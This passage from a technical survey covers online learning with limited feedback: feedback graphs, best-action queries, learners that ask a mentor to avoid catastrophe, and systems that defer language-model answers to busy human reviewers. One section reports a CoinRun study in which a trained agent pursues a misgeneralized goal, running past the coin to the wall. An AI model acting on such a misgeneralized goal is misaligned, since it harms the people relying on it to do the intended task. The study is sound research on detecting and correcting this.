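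The algorithm first plays all actions in turn to estimate how often each arrow appears. It then keeps the arrows that appear often enough and runs a method for fixed graphs. With 100 templates and a million messages, the learner must try every template about 4,400 times, using 442,000 messages, before the threshold for keeping an arrow falls to 25%. The method therefore suits much longer runs. A company that already knows how often reviewers score related templates can skip the first phase.

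### Graphs that the learner never sees

To calculate P(i), the learner must know which other actions would have revealed the loss of i, but it may see only the scores that a check produced. Cohen, Hazan and Koren (2016), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs*, proved that the additional scores can then be useless. If an adversary chooses both the losses and the graphs, the best possible regret is of order √(KT), as with bandit feedback, even if every check scores nearly all actions.

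In the proof, every action fails on half of the rounds except one, which fails slightly less often. With a million messages and 100 templates, the best template fails on 49.875% of messages. When another template is in use, the adversary removes about 0.5% of the best template's successes and none of its failures. This removes only about one in 400 of its scores, but the remaining scores contain equal numbers of successes and failures, as they do for every other template. The learner therefore has to use the best template to identify it, and learns nothing about which one it is from using the other 99.

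If the learner does not always see the loss of its own decision, a hidden graph can make learning impossible. Suppose one action always loses 1/2. The other loses 0 or 1, and the learner does not see a quarter of its results, whichever action it plays. The results it does see are half zeros and half ones. If all the unseen results are zeros, the second action's average loss is 3/8, and if they are all ones, it is 5/8. The learner cannot tell which is true, so in one of the two cases its regret is at least T/16.

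Both constructions require the missing scores to depend on the losses. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the graphs do not depend on them, Cohen and colleagues achieve regret of order √(αT), up to logarithms, without seeing any graph. Their learner works in passes. In each pass, it repeatedly plays a random action whose loss it has not yet seen in that pass, until it has seen every action's loss. With ten groups, a pass scores all 100 templates in ten plays. After enough passes, the learner drops the templates with clearly higher average losses. It uses plain averages, so it never needs P(i).

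Esposito and colleagues allow adversarial losses but assume that the arrows appear independently of those losses. Their learner also does better than it would with bandit feedback. A company that relies on additional scores should therefore find out why some are missing. Reviewers who skip related templates at random do little harm, but the scores become misleading if reviewers are more likely to skip templates that did well.

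### When related outputs are only similar

So far, a check has revealed the true losses of related actions. But often the company only assumes that similar templates perform similarly, so its scores for the other nine are guesses.

If the errors in these guesses average out to zero, they act like noise. In *Online learning with noisy side observations*, Kocák, Neu and Valko (2016) give each arrow a weight s between 0 and 1. The learner observes s times the true loss plus 1 − s times noise with mean zero, but always sees the loss of its own choice exactly. The regret is of order √(α*T), up to logarithms, where α* is the smallest value of α(ε)/ε² over all ε, and α(ε) is computed using only arrows with a weight of at least ε.

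If all the weights within a group are 0.5, α* is 10/0.25 = 40, and the rate for a million messages is about 6,300. If the weights are below about 0.32, α* is 100, and the side observations no longer improve the rate. The learner multiplies each observation by its weight, so unreliable observations count for less. It doesn't need to find the best threshold, which would be hard to compute in large graphs.

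A reviewer who gives a group only one overall score creates a more serious problem. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe a version of the graph problem in which the learner sees only the average loss of the action it played and those linked to it. With ten separate groups of ten templates, the learner would see the same average whichever template in a group it played. It could find the best group but never the best template within it, so regret would grow in proportion to T.

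Similarity between actions is more useful when the learner observes real rewards. *Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms* (Qi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) links two actions if their average rewards differ by less than a fixed amount, and assumes that playing one reveals the actual reward of the other. The regret is then of order √T, up to logarithms, whatever the independence number. Any action not linked to the best one is worse by at least the fixed amount, so the learner can rule it out quickly. One motivating example is a music service that infers from a user's reaction to one song that the user will like a similar one. But such an inference can be wrong in the same direction every time, and more data does not remove this error.

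Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the T^{3/4} Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs*, analyze this case. They needed it for a broker who sets one price for a buyer and another for a seller and sees only whether a trade takes place. From the result at one pair of prices, the broker can estimate the result at related pairs, but only approximately. In their general model, the rewards of each action are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the learner can estimate the reward of a linked action with a systematic error of at most ε. The regret is at most of order

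√(αT) + εT

up to logarithms. For each action, their learner averages all direct and indirect estimates, adds a margin for random error and another ε for the systematic error, and plays the action with the highest result. If two templates in a group differ by less than the error in the guesses, this learner may use the worse one throughout the run.

The term εT grows faster than the savings from sharing feedback. Sharing within groups improves on the rate √(100T) only if √(10T) + εT is smaller, which limits the error that the company can accept:

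| Messages | Rate without sharing | Rate with perfect sharing | Largest useful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 320 | 6.8 percentage points |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 3,200 | 0.68 percentage points |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 32,000 | 0.068 percentage points |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show only the order of magnitude. A rough guess about similarity can help at the start of a run, when the company has few scores for each template. Later, the learner should rely more on the scores each template received directly.

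The company can test its guess by having reviewers score two templates from a group on the same messages. If the two templates' results differ on 10% of messages, about 2,000 of these double checks would measure the difference in failure rates with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. For a million messages, the guess is useful only if its error is no larger than about 0.7 points, so confirming that it is accurate enough would take several times as many double checks.

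## Asking for the answer before acting

A check made after a decision helps the learner decide better later, but it can't prevent the loss in that round. A check made before the decision can also prevent that loss. For example, a platform that moderates posts can have reviewers read them either before or after its software decides whether to flag them, and the reviewers do the same amount of work in both cases.

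### Checks that also prevent the loss

*Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* assumes that in up to m of the T rounds, the learner can find out which action is best before it chooses. The table shows how the best possible regret grows, ignoring factors that depend on the number of actions.

| What the learner sees | Checks after acting | Checks before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | √T | the smaller of √T and T/m |
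| Only the checked answers | T/√m | the smaller of T/√m and T²/m² |

For a million rounds, the four terms are:

| Checks | √T | T/m | T/√m | T²/m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 3,162 | 100 |

If the learner sees only the checked answers, asking before acting does not improve the rate at 10,000 checks, because the two terms are equal there. At 100,000 checks, it lowers the rate from 3,162 to 100.

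If the learner sees every answer and checks 1% of the messages, the rate for its regret falls from 1,000 errors to 100. This is a much larger gain than one might expect, which is about 1% of the regret, or 10 errors. The gain is larger because a check can also prevent errors that the best filter would have made. In those rounds the learner does better than the filter it is compared with, which offsets regret from other rounds.

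Suppose the best filter makes L* errors, and the learner would make R more than that without checks. If the learner checks at random, each of its errors has the same chance of falling on a checked message, so the checks prevent a fraction m/T of all its errors:

regret with checks = R − (m/T) × (L* + R)

The table applies this to a million messages, a hundred filters and 10,000 checks. The learner sees every answer and sets its learning rate to suit L*.

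| Errors of the best filter | Regret bound without checks | Errors prevented | Regret bound with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 430 | 200 | 230 |
| 50,000 | 680 | 510 | 180 |
| 500,000 | 1,500 | 5,000 | −3,500 |

When the best filter makes few errors, the learner finds it quickly and has little regret to begin with. When the best filter makes many errors, the checks prevent more errors than learning adds, so the learner makes fewer errors than any of the filters.

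The learner does not need to know L* to benefit. With learning rate η, exponential weights has an expected total loss of at most

(L* + (ln N)/η) / (1 − η)

Random checks multiply this loss by 1 − m/T. If η = m/T, the two factors cancel, leaving L* + (T/m) ln N. The regret is therefore at most (T/m) ln N for any L*, or about 460 in the example.

If the learner sees only the checked answers, importance weighting produces estimated losses as large as T/m, and the denominator becomes 1 − ηT/m. The factors then cancel at η = m²/T², which gives a regret bound of (T²/m²) ln N. With a hundred filters and 100,000 checks, the bound is again about 460, compared with 9,600 for checks after acting. With 10,000 checks, it is about 46,000, worse than the 30,300 for checks after acting. The two bounds are equal at about 13,200 checks.

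No learner can improve on these rates, because an adversary can give two experts the same loss in nearly every round. A check then rarely prevents any regret, but the few rounds in which the experts differ are still enough to cause it. With 100,000 checks and no other feedback, the hardest case occurs when the experts differ in roughly one round in a thousand, ignoring constants.

### When the learner sees only its own results

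A company that chooses among reply templates may see only how well the template it used worked. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries*, show that asking for the best action first can then be almost useless. In their example, each of two actions is better in half of the rounds. A check reveals the better action in that round, and the learner then sees its reward. The check's answer and the reward look the same whichever action is better on average, because the actions differ only in how they perform when they are worse. The gain from choosing correctly is also small. Regret is therefore at least of order √(T − m) for T rounds and m checks, which is about 950 for a million rounds with 100,000 checks.

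This construction requires the rewards of the two actions to be linked. If the actions' rewards are independent of each other and come from fixed distributions, the rate is again the smaller of T/m and √(T − m), up to logarithms and the number of actions. Suppose two templates each succeed half the time, independently of each other. At least one succeeds on 75% of messages, so each check raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. If the results hardly vary, a check helps little, but the learner needs only a few observations to compare the templates. The algorithm of Bacchiocchi and colleagues uses all its checks in the first m rounds, discards what it learned from them, and then runs a bandit algorithm that accounts for the variance of the rewards.

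### When one error can end the run

These results concern the sum of losses of at most 1 per round, so good decisions later can make up for an early mistake. Later decisions cannot make up for a surgical robot's fatal error. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that must avoid such errors, which they call catastrophes.

The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding it for the whole run is the product of the payoffs. A payoff of 99.9% in every round gives a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds and a 0.005% chance for 10,000.

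In each round, the learner can ask a reviewer, called the mentor, which action they would take. The mentor's policy is a fixed rule that assigns an action to every input, and it need not be optimal. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's.

Plaut and colleagues require the total regret, not just the regret per round, to approach zero as the planned length of the run, T, increases. An extra risk of 1/√T per round approaches zero, but over 10,000 rounds it is a 1% risk taken 10,000 times, which the learner has practically no chance of surviving. The share of rounds in which the learner asks must also approach zero, because a learner could otherwise avoid all regret by always asking.

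A learner cannot reliably avoid irreversible mistakes by trial and error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in a follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They describe two unknown actions, one leading to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell", and neither can be undone. A learner that can only try them chooses Hell half the time. Asking after acting would not help, because the answer would come too late.

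### Similar situations

The learner also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as good for a similar input. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a for input x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action for x. For any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ s × (distance between x and x′)

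The number s is fixed. If s = 1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from x′ to x adds at most one percentage point of risk.

Even with this assumption, the task is impossible if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is safe, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle, where it equals s divided by twice the number of sections.

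Suppose a learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, with s = 1 and about 31,600 sections. The learner can only guess in the sections where it asks no question, which are at least 97% of them. It takes the wrong action about 484,000 times, each with an average risk of catastrophe of about eight in a million. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 2%, compared with 100% for the mentor. For any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, the adversary can choose the number of sections so that regret approaches 1.

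The main theorem therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, where no error is catastrophic. This holds in two cases:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. An adversary may then choose any inputs.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the adversary chooses only the distribution of each input, which must not be too concentrated on a small set of inputs.

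Cutoffs on a continuous scale are learnable in the second case because the adversary can no longer place every input in the middle of the remaining range. In both cases, some learner has regret that approaches zero as T grows, as does the share of rounds in which it asks a question.

### When the learner asks

The algorithm keeps a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the class, and it runs exponential weights on them. A round proceeds as follows:

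1. With a fixed probability p, the learner asks the mentor and updates the weights.
2. If it has not asked, it draws a policy according to the weights. That policy proposes an action.
3. The learner searches its stored examples for the nearest earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If this input is farther away than a threshold r, or if there is none, the learner asks, follows the mentor and stores the new example.
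4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Step 3 depends on the action as well as the input. An input can be close to many earlier ones, but if the mentor chose a different action for all of them, the learner still asks.

The random questions limit how often the learner deviates from the mentor, and the distance rule limits how much each deviation can add to the risk. When the mentor's payoffs are the higher ones, the difference between two products of probabilities is at most the sum of the differences between their factors. Hence

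regret ≤ (number of deviations) × s × r

Suppose there are a million rounds and two actions, the inputs lie on a line of length 1, s = 1, and one of a hundred candidate policies matches the mentor's exactly. Plaut and colleagues' settings are then p = 10% and r = 0.0001.

The T²/m² result for best-action queries bounds the deviations. With 100,000 random questions, it limits the learner to about 920 deviations on average. Each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about nine percentage points below the mentor's.

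The distance rule makes the learner ask additional questions. Suppose the learner asked about two inputs, the proposed action was right both times, and the mentor chose the same action for both. Those inputs must be more than 0.0001 apart, so a line of length 1 has room for about 10,000 of them per action. The proposal was wrong in at most 920 other questions, so the learner asks in at most about 12% of rounds.

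### The effect of dimension

In n dimensions, many more inputs can be far apart from one another, so the learner has to ask more often. Regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of rounds in which the learner asks is at most of order T^(−1/(4n+2)). These rates omit logarithms and factors for s, the complexity of the policy class and the spread of the inputs.

The follow-up needs fewer questions. It uses the fact that the mentor's own policy never errs in predicting the mentor, so the number of deviations falls as T/m instead of T²/m². Both regret and the share of questions are then of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million rounds, the rates are:

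| Dimensions | Regret, 2024 | Share of questions, 2024 | Both, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% | 93% |

In the follow-up paper, halving the share of rounds in which the learner asks takes about four million times as many rounds when there are ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds hardly improve with time when the number of dimensions, n, is large, and suggest giving the learner a set of examples before it starts.

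Computation is another obstacle. In the one-dimensional example, the guaranteed size of the list of candidate policies is about 10^56 for a class with VC dimension 10. According to the follow-up, the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

The follow-up also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards in an environment that the learner's actions can change permanently. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same situation and then acts independently, so if the learner ends up in Hell, every later reward it misses counts toward its regret. If the total risk of an irreversible deviation is 3%, the expected loss is at most about 3% of the rewards. Regret can therefore be about T times the total risk. This product is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which still grows more slowly than T.

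### If the mentor is unreliable or absent

The guarantee compares the learner with the mentor, so it provides little assurance if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a 0.1% risk per round has almost no chance of getting through 10,000 rounds safely, so any learner's regret is close to zero. Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. They add that their bounds limit how quickly the learner falls behind an imperfect mentor.

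The model also assumes that the mentor answers before the learner has to act. A driver who must take over a car within a second, or a reviewer with a queue, may be unable to answer in time. The follow-up lists the mentor's availability as an open problem.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) offers a partial answer. Its learner has no mentor but can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The learner knows one kind of input for which acting is beneficial, and it assumes that rewards change only gradually as inputs become less like that kind.

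It abstains on every input farther away than ln T, about 14 units for a million rounds. It divides the region within this distance into small cubes and acts in each until the results show with high confidence that acting there is harmful. Errors inside the region can be large, but their size is bounded. If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than T.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution is necessary. If very distant inputs are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But if all inputs are far away, no learner can safely find out where acting helps, and regret grows in proportion to T.

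The guarantee is also weak for short runs. In one dimension, its main term is T^(2/3) × (ln T)², which, ignoring constants, falls below T only after about 25 million rounds. And the guarantee is useful only if abstaining is safe, which is not the case for a car that abstains by stopping in the middle of a motorway.

### If the learner misjudges similarity

Local generalization can fail if the learner represents its inputs badly. The follow-up gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a representation that recorded only size would treat two very different cases as similar. The authors reply that a suitable representation only has to exist, and that the learner does not need to know it in full, or know s, as long as it can measure the distance to the nearest earlier example. But they concede that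 measuring this distance perfectly amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation, which is an unsolved problem.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested how well a learner recognizes unfamiliar situations in CoinRun, a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the learner ran past it to the right-hand wall. An agent trained on the test levels served as the mentor.

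Asking for help when the agent was uncertain about its next action improved the results on 1,000 test levels. But the agent asked mostly at the wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking just as often but at random times worked significantly better, probably because more of the help came early in the level. Using a standard anomaly detector to decide when to ask, applied to either the images or the agent's internal representation of them, worked about as well as asking at random.

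Trinh and colleagues then used the test levels themselves to train two rules for when to ask, to see how much improvement was possible. Both did far better than all the other methods. The rule that saw the images asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The rule that saw only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges. This suggests that the agent's representation did not include the coin.

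The experiment covers one game and one training method, but it shows how a distance measure can fail. A level with the coin in an unusual place looks familiar in such a representation. If the distance rule in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues failed in the same way, the random questions would still limit the learner to about 920 deviations in the one-dimensional example, but any one of them could be catastrophic.

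## Language models with few expert reviews

Asking before acting works only if a reviewer is free to answer. When a language model handles customer or medical questions, people can review only a small share of its answers, and a question sent to them may have to wait. Researchers have recently applied the theory to four systems of this kind:

| System | Decision in each round | What a review reveals |
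|---|---|---|
| Review queue | use the model's answer or send the question to reviewers | whether the model was right |
| Model selection | which of several models answers | the quality of one answer or of all models' answers |
| Fine-tuning | which of the listed options is right | the right option |
| Classification | guess a label or ask a reviewer | the right label |

### Sending questions to busy reviewers

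Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a learner that decides which of a language model's answers people should review. In their experiments, a round proceeds as follows:

1. A question arrives. The model generates 20 answers and proposes the most common one. The share of the 20 that agree with it is the confidence score.
2. The learner sees the score and the length of the review queue. It either uses the proposed answer or sends the question to the reviewers.
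3. If it uses the answer, it never finds out whether the answer was right. If it sends the question, the reviewers supply the right answer, which also shows whether the model was right. This information arrives only when they have dealt with the question.

A wrong answer adds a loss of 1, and each review adds 0.25. Every question in the queue adds 0.03 per round. The queue holds at most eight questions, and the reviewers have a 35% chance of finishing one each round.

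As in apple tasting, only one of the two decisions brings feedback, but here the loss from that decision depends on earlier ones. Each question sent for review makes the queue one question longer until the reviewers clear the queue. If three questions are already waiting, this takes about ten rounds on average and adds about 0.31 to the loss. The review itself adds 0.25, for a total of 0.56, so sending the question is worthwhile only if the model's answer has more than a 56% chance of being wrong.

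The formulas of Saketos and colleagues give these cutoffs for the last round of a run:

| Questions waiting | Cost of added waiting | Full cost of a review | Send if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 9% |

Earlier in the run, the cutoffs are the same or lower, because a longer queue also increases the penalty for sending later questions. An answer with a 50% chance of being right should therefore go to the reviewers when they have little to do and to the user when they are busy, which a fixed confidence cutoff does not allow.

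### Learning how far to trust the model

The learner does not know in advance how accurate the model is at each confidence score. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, calculates the lowest plausible accuracy given the reviews so far and decides as if this were the true accuracy.

Suppose the model was right in 80% of the reviewed answers with a certain score. In a run of 100,000 questions, the lowest plausible accuracy is 24% after 20 reviews, 63% after 200 and just over 69% after 500. By the cutoffs in the table, the learner uses answers with this score after 20 reviews only if at least six questions are waiting. After 200 reviews, one waiting question is enough, and after 500 the learner uses them even if the queue is empty.

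This caution is necessary because a learner that overestimates the model stops sending questions for expert review and receives no more evidence. A learner that relies on plain averages can make this mistake after a few lucky answers. In 100 runs with one small model on competition mathematics, such a learner's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658.

Regret here compares the learner with the best rule that is given the accuracies and has the same queue. With K possible scores, KL-PBD has regret of order √(KT), up to logarithms. If every accuracy that differs from a cutoff is at least γ away from it, the regret is only of order K(ln T)/γ. As with cheap inspections, the closer an accuracy is to the cutoff, the less an unnecessary review adds to the regret. The delay adds little regret because at most eight results can be outstanding at any time. Saketos and colleagues also prove that these rates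 are essentially the best possible.

They tested the method on questions with known answers from three datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exams (MedMCQA). Each run drew 100,000 questions at random from one dataset. The table shows the average regret over 100 runs with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

| Method | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Medical exams |
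|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD with less caution | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain averages | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence score taken as the accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learns accuracies but ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On the medical questions, the confidence score was almost useless. Accuracy hardly changed with the score below 100%, and even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time, so a learner that took the score at face value did poorly. The score was more informative on competition mathematics, where a learner that trusted it did better than KL-PBD, even in runs of 200,000 questions. The less cautious version had the lowest regret on all three datasets, but the regret bounds do not apply to it. The bounds are also far above the measured regret. With 21 equally common scores, the worst-case bound is about 23,000.

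Ignoring the queue did little harm when reviewers were fast, but a lot when they were slow. In runs of 50,000 medical questions, a learner that ignored the queue had a regret of 158 when reviewers finished a question in every round, compared with 113 for KL-PBD. When reviewers finished one in only 20% of rounds, its regret was 10,060, compared with 66 for KL-PBD.

A system can have low regret and still give many wrong answers, because the benchmark it is compared with has the same shortage of reviewers. In a simulation with different costs, the model alone was right 68% of the time. The system's accuracy was 77% with reviewers who finished a question in 20% of rounds, and 99% with reviewers who finished one in every round. Regret was small in both cases, at 194 and 81 over 50,000 rounds, so the learner used even the slow reviewers almost as well as possible.

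### The same problem in content moderation

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study a review queue for social media posts. They cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer a month. Their learner decides whether to keep or remove each post, whether to add it to the queue, and which waiting post the reviewers should read next.

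The learner sees only a post's type unless the post is reviewed, which reveals how harmful or beneficial that individual post is. Platforms usually send a post to reviewers if its estimated harmfulness lies between two fixed cutoffs. But a post isn't always worth reviewing just because harm and benefit nearly cancel out on average for its type.

Suppose a type A post is equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good. Without reviews, the platform loses an average of 0.5 units per post compared with judging every post correctly, whether it keeps or removes them all. Suppose also that 10% of type B posts do 20 units of harm each and 90% do 5 units of good. The average type B post does 2.5 units of good, so the platform keeps them all and loses an average of 2 units per post. Reviewing a type B post therefore prevents four times as much loss on average as reviewing a type A post, even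 though type A is the borderline case.

The algorithm of Lykouris and Weng adds a post to the review queue if the loss that a review would prevent per period, multiplied by the time the post stays up and a suitable weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With K types and posts that stay up for at most ℓ periods, its regret per period is of order √(Kℓ). Relying only on the software or only on the reviewers can lead to regret per period of order ℓ. For K = 10 and ℓ = 10,000, these rates are about 320 and 10,000, ignoring constants. The algorithm's regret per period does not approach zero as the number of periods grows, because the benchmark assumes that reviewers read every post in the queue immediately.

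If the platform has to learn the averages, a common approach is to assume that each review prevents the largest loss consistent with the evidence. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail because it counts only the benefit for the post under review, when the platform may also learn from the review that it should keep a type of post it has been removing. Their learner therefore has a second queue for posts of types that it is unsure whether to keep. This queue holds one post at a time and takes priority over the main one. Learning then adds a term of order Kℓ/√T to the regret per period, up to logarithms, and this term does vanish in long runs.

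Saketos and colleagues do not need a second queue because reviews do not change the model's answers. Their learner only has to determine when to use those answers.

### Choosing a model for each prompt

Reviews can also show which of K models should answer a prompt. In the system of Wei and colleagues, mentioned earlier, the learner can request only m ratings for T prompts. It represents a prompt as a list x of d numbers, called an embedding, which a language model computes from the text. The average rating of model a is assumed to be a weighted sum of these numbers:

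average rating of model a = θₐ·x

The learner has to estimate the weights θₐ. Suppose the first number measures how mathematical a prompt is and the second how literary. If model A has weights 0.8 and 0.4 and model B has 0.5 and 0.7, A is better for a purely mathematical prompt, with an average rating of 0.8 against 0.5. For a prompt that scores 0.5 on both, the two models tie at 0.6.

Regret compares the learner with the best model for each prompt, which is a stricter benchmark than the best single model. Wei and colleagues list six models for Nectar, a dataset of 183,000 prompts with answers from several models. The most successful of the six gave the best answer only 32% of the time.

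The learner chooses a model first, then decides whether to request a rating. It could instead have answers to similar earlier prompts rated before each choice, but this would require new ratings every round and soon use up the budget. A rating informs only later choices, so it doesn't have to be for the current prompt. The learner requests one about every T/m rounds and can use it on any unrated earlier prompt.

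It chooses the prompt whose rating is hardest to predict from the ratings it already has. Let V be a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all rated prompts. The learner picks the prompt with the largest value of

xᵀV⁻¹x

which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. In the example with two numbers, suppose the learner has ratings for nine purely mathematical prompts and one purely literary one. If V started as the identity matrix, its diagonal is now 10 and 2. The uncertainty is 1/10 for another mathematical prompt and 1/2 for another literary one, so the learner requests a rating for the literary one.

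If each rating covers all K models, the regret is at most of order dT/√m, up to logarithmic factors. The proof relies on the learner picking a prompt at least as uncertain as every unrated prompt since the last rating. The total uncertainty over a stretch of T/m rounds is therefore at most T/m times that of the one rated prompt, and each rating reduces the remaining uncertainty. The bound depends on m in the same way as for random checks.

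The learner can also follow a fixed schedule safely, because it can look back and rate prompts that arrived between rating rounds. If it could rate only the current prompt, its regret might grow in proportion to T.

If a rating covers only the answer the learner used, it provides information about one model instead of K, and the bound rises to order dT√(K/m). The learner keeps separate estimates for each model, favors models whose ratings are uncertain, and requests a rating after every T/m uses of a model. If answers from some models are more expensive to rate, it requests those ratings proportionally less often.

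Wei and colleagues ran a simulation with 60,000 prompts from Nectar and six models, and compared their method with one that always rates the current prompt. The table shows the regret.

| Ratings | All models rated, looking back | All models rated, current prompt | One answer rated, looking back | One answer rated, current prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 2,000 | 441 | 408 | 3,084 | 3,580 |
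| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 129 | 1,839 | 2,538 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Looking back reduced regret by 5% to 28% when each rating covered one answer. When each rating covered all models, looking back made little difference, and with 1,000 or 2,000 ratings the simpler method had a lower average regret. This contradicts the paper's statement that looking back is consistently better. Whether a rating covered one answer or all models mattered far more, changing the look-back method's measured regret by a factor of 5 to 21, although the two bounds differ by a factor of only √6, or about 2.4.

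The simulation provides little evidence about whether ratings are linear in the embedding. Wei and colleagues fitted the weights θₐ to judgments made by GPT-4 rather than by a person, and they appear to have treated the fitted weights as the true ones, which would make the linear model correct by construction.

### Fine-tuning with a limited number of labels

A review can also change the model itself. In *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on multiple-choice questions but obtain the right answer, or label, for only a share β of them. In each round, the model scores every option and picks one. The score is a weighted sum of features from a language model that stays fixed or changes slowly, and training adjusts these weights.

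When the learner receives a label, it adjusts the weights to reduce

−ln(probability of the right option) + λ × (change in the probabilities)

The first part, the cross-entropy, is 1.61 if the model gives the right option a probability of 20% and 0.22 if the probability is 80%. The second part uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the new probabilities differ from those of the previous version. This part prevents a few labels from changing the model too much.

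To decide when to request a label, the learner calculates a range of plausible scores for each option. It requests one if the distance from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit exceeds

c / √(1 + number of labels so far)

With c = 1, this cutoff is 1 at the start, 0.1 after 99 labels and 0.01 after 9,999.

The rule can waste labels on easy questions. Suppose the learner is certain that one option scores between 0.88 and 0.92 and the only other option between 0.08 and 0.12. It already knows which is better, but the distance from 0.08 to 0.92 is 0.84, so it still requests a label once the cutoff is below that. It skips a question only if all options have nearly the same score.

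Wang and colleagues state a regret bound of order √(dB) + c√B, up to logarithms, where d is the number of features and B = βT is the number of labels. This cannot be right, since it would mean that regret falls as labels become scarcer. The error is in the treatment of skipped questions. Each of them can add as much regret as the cutoff, but the proof adds up the cutoffs as if the learner skipped only as many questions as it had labels. In fact it skips T − B. If the labels are spread evenly over the run, the sum is about 2c(1 − β)T/√B. For 20,000 questions and c = 1, the difference is large when β is small:

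| Share labeled | Labels | Skipped questions according to the proof | Sum over all skipped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 89 | 805 |
| 1% | 200 | 28 | 2,800 |

Apart from the factor 1 − β, the corrected term grows as T/√B, the usual rate for random checks. Even this rate assumes that the ranges of plausible scores are valid and that the labels do not run out early. In the published pseudocode, the ranges narrow after every question, even when the learner receives no label.

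The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 10,178 questions from the medical exam dataset MedQA and tested it on 1,273 others. Accuracy was 59.2% with all the labels, 58.3% with half of them, 57.2% with a quarter and 55.9% with a tenth. Using about 1,000 labels instead of the full set therefore lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

This comparison does not include a model trained on randomly chosen labels, so it does not show whether the rule for requesting labels helped. It also omits the accuracy before fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement the smaller budgets preserved. Another table in the paper reports accuracy before fine-tuning, but its MedQA figures are much lower and hard to reconcile with the first set. In that table, accuracy was 25.2% before training, 38.1% after training with all labels and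 34.8% with the label budget. The budgeted version reached 91% of the accuracy achieved with all labels, but only about 74% of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues compared their rule with random label requests in a simulation with 20 features, where the linear model was correct. With labels for 10% of 20,000 rounds, total regret was about 49 for their rule and 457 for random requests. With labels for every round, it was 40.

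### Inferring answers from earlier ones

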